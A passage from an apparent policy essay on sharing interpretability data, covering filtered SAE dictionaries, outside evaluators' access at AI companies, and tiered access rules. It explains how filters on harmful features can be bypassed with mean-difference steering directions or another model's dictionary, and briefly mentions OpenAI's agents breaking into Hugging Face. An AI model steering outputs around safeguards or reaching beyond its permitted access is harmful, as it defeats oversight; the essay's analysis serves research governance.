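Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal acts. Goodfire traced them to the public collection of chatbot conversations it had used to train the dictionaries. It kept unfiltered versions and offered them to safety researchers who asked by email. Goodfire also argued that releasing dictionaries for the open models of the time wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk from biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. It made that argument in 2024, and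 open models have become far more capable since.

An obvious objection is that filtering a dictionary achieves little when anyone can download the model. A person with the weights doesn't need a dictionary to find a direction for steering. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made directions for 334 concepts with a simple subtraction:

direction = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

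They used 48 texts of each kind per concept. Someone who wanted the model to write about a violent crime could collect 96 texts in an afternoon, or ask another language model to write them.

A second way around the filter is to use a dictionary for another model. Puri and colleagues used their atlas and Gemma Scope features related to secrets and deception to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards those subjects, without a Llama dictionary. If one publisher removes a feature and another leaves it in, the filter mostly delays a determined person.

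The objection is weaker for a hosted service, which is how Goodfire first offered its features. Its customers could steer Llama 3.3 70B without the 140 gigabytes of GPU memory the model needs, and many of them probably couldn't have written the steering code. Removing a feature from the service took away their easy way to steer with it. It also let Goodfire avoid producing violent text on request with its own machines, which is a good enough reason for a company to filter features, even if other people can produce the same text on their own hardware.

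Filtering features out of a downloadable dictionary causes problems for research. The remaining features have to rebuild each activation, so removing one can make the reconstruction much worse. In the toy dictionary with eight directions, removing feature 5 raises the squared length lost from 0.7% to 43%. Researchers who study harmful behaviour would lose the features they most need, and others might wrongly conclude that the model has no such features.

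An archive could hide the labels and excerpts of disturbing features from casual visitors but leave the weights complete, so the dictionary still works. This would keep graphic text off a page that students might open. It wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to misuse the features, since a new label costs about a cent to write.

### What outside assessors can see at closed laboratories

Outsiders can record activations from a closed model only if the company that owns it allows them to. Several companies have recently given outside evaluators more access, but mostly to the text that models write.

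In February and March 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies gave METR the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It also says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Archives could adopt this practice, because a record is much more useful when it states what its owner withheld and whether the omission matters.

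Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, wants to go further and have evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

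Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like" access in October 2026. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. If their access matches that of Anthropic's interpretability team, it includes activations, which they could inspect but wouldn't be free to share.

OpenAI followed in November with a more limited programme, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the AI research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details:

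| Assessor | What it can examine | Particular rules for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
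| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | "Model internals", using Goodfire's own software | General lessons; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Only Goodfire's assignment clearly includes activations. Apollo and METR have access to checkpoints, which might let them record some activations, but an evaluator can also sample text from a checkpoint without seeing any. Transluce can ask for more access during its work and will report what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full, unredacted findings.

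Goodfire also has the most complicated relationship with OpenAI of any assessor. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability. The arrangement offers little to anyone hoping to see the data, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its own training.

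Critics have focused on how this pilot differs from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised earlier. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The agreement does let Apollo explain such limits publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot.

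None of these arrangements lets other researchers study the activations. If Goodfire publishes a finding about a feature in an OpenAI model, readers can't train a second dictionary or look at the excerpts the label is based on, so they will have to trust Goodfire and OpenAI.

Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing activations. The width of an activation reveals something about the model's design, and a rival could train its own model to imitate the activations. Activations from the very end of a model are especially sensitive, because an outsider with enough of them and the full next-token scores they produce could calculate the output matrix, which is part of the model's weights. A company could avoid that by releasing activations from a middle layer instead. If it also recorded them on public text and waited until it had retired the model, no user's conversation would be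 involved and the imitation risk would be smaller.

### Access tiers in neuroscience archives

Neuroscience archives had to deal with privacy early, because some of their data come from patients. The BRAIN Initiative's seven archives use different names for their access rules, but Iyer and colleagues' descriptions fit four broad types:

| Rule | Who can use the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Most of OpenNeuro |
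| Embargoed | The contributors and people they choose, until a set date | DANDI, for data awaiting publication |
| Restricted | People whom the archive or the data's owner approves | Human genetic data in NeMO, where participants' consent requires it |
| Data use agreement | People who accept written conditions | Some public and some private datasets in DABI |

Archives can combine these rules. At DABI, everyone needs an account to request data. For private datasets, users also have to send a formal request, which the dataset's owner approves or rejects. Some datasets, including public ones, also come with a data use agreement.

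Embargoes are the simplest access rule to run because they end automatically. OpenNeuro normally makes a dataset public 36 months after its first complete version, and contributors can ask for 12 months more. That gives a laboratory up to four years to publish its own analyses. Four years would be far too long in interpretability, since the model a dictionary was trained on and the method used to train it can both be out of date by then.

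The other rules need continuing work because someone has to read each request, check who is asking and record the conditions. If approval depends on the dataset's owner, requests may go unanswered after that person changes jobs. Restricted data are also harder to use in bulk, because a researcher running a program to search hundreds of datasets would have to negotiate a separate agreement for each one.

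OpenNeuro requires contributors to remove 18 kinds of identifying detail listed in US health privacy rules before they upload data, and to erase facial features from brain scans that show them. Contributors also need participants' consent for the access tier they have chosen, and if they want to use several archives, the consent has to fit the rules of each.

Consent is a difficult basis for sharing because nobody can describe all the future risks. According to studies cited by Iyer and colleagues, it is impossible to "future-proof" consent for this reason. For example, a company could have released activations from private chats in 2024, sincerely believing that the text was safe. When SIPIT appeared the following year, the company couldn't have recalled the copies others had downloaded.

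### A tier for each kind of interpretability data

An archive can open restricted data later but can't take back data it has made public, which is a reason to be cautious with anything derived from private text. But most interpretability data come from open models and public text, and a restricted tier for those data would take work to run and protect very little.

| Data | Suggested access | Reasons for | Reasons against |
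|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from open models on public text | Public | Anyone can regenerate them | The text's owners may object to its redistribution |
| Activations from private conversations | Restricted, with an agreement, or not stored at all | They show how people really use models | Users' text and traits are recoverable |
| Dictionary weights | Public, after a short embargo if the makers want to publish first | Research needs complete dictionaries | They make some harmful steering easier |
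| Feature records | Public, with a warning on disturbing excerpts | Readers need the excerpts to check labels | Excerpts can contain personal or copyrighted text |
| Feature labels | Public | More readers can find more mistakes | A label may repeat a name from an excerpt |
| Attribution graphs | Private until the person who wrote the prompt shares them | Others can check a published claim | The graph contains the whole prompt |
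| Activations from closed models | Embargoed until the model retires, then available under an agreement | Outsiders can't get them any other way | Rivals could use them to copy the model |

Dictionaries trained on private conversations are harder to classify than the table suggests. A dictionary contains directions and no documents, so it should reveal much less than activations do. But Goodfire suspected that its SAE had memorized text that appears in almost every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. A dictionary might also memorize a detail that one user repeated thousands of times. Before releasing such a dictionary, a company could run it on public text and publish only the resulting excerpts and labels. Before the release, employees should inspect any feature that is never active on the public text.

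Before using private conversations, researchers should ask whether they need real ones. They could pay people to write conversations and agree to their release, or have a language model write them, and then publish the activations. These conversations would miss some of what real users do. That may not matter for many questions, such as how a model represents a user's occupation, and any group could check the results without applying for access.

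If the research requires real conversations, the company could run researchers' code on its own servers and return only summary results. The software would have to reject requests for individual activations, since releasing those would amount to releasing the text. It should also reject requests for averages over very small groups, because an average over a single conversation would expose that conversation's data.

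An agreement to share a closed model's activations should forbid recipients from trying to recover private text or train a competing model. It should also let researchers publish unfavourable findings, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does. The agreement would bind only the people who sign it, so the company would still rely on them to keep the files secure. A first release could be small enough to limit the damage from a leak. If each activation vector had 10,000 numbers, a million tokens from one middle layer would take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. That is enough data to run ICA, train simple classifiers, and take a first look at a model that outsiders have never been able to study.
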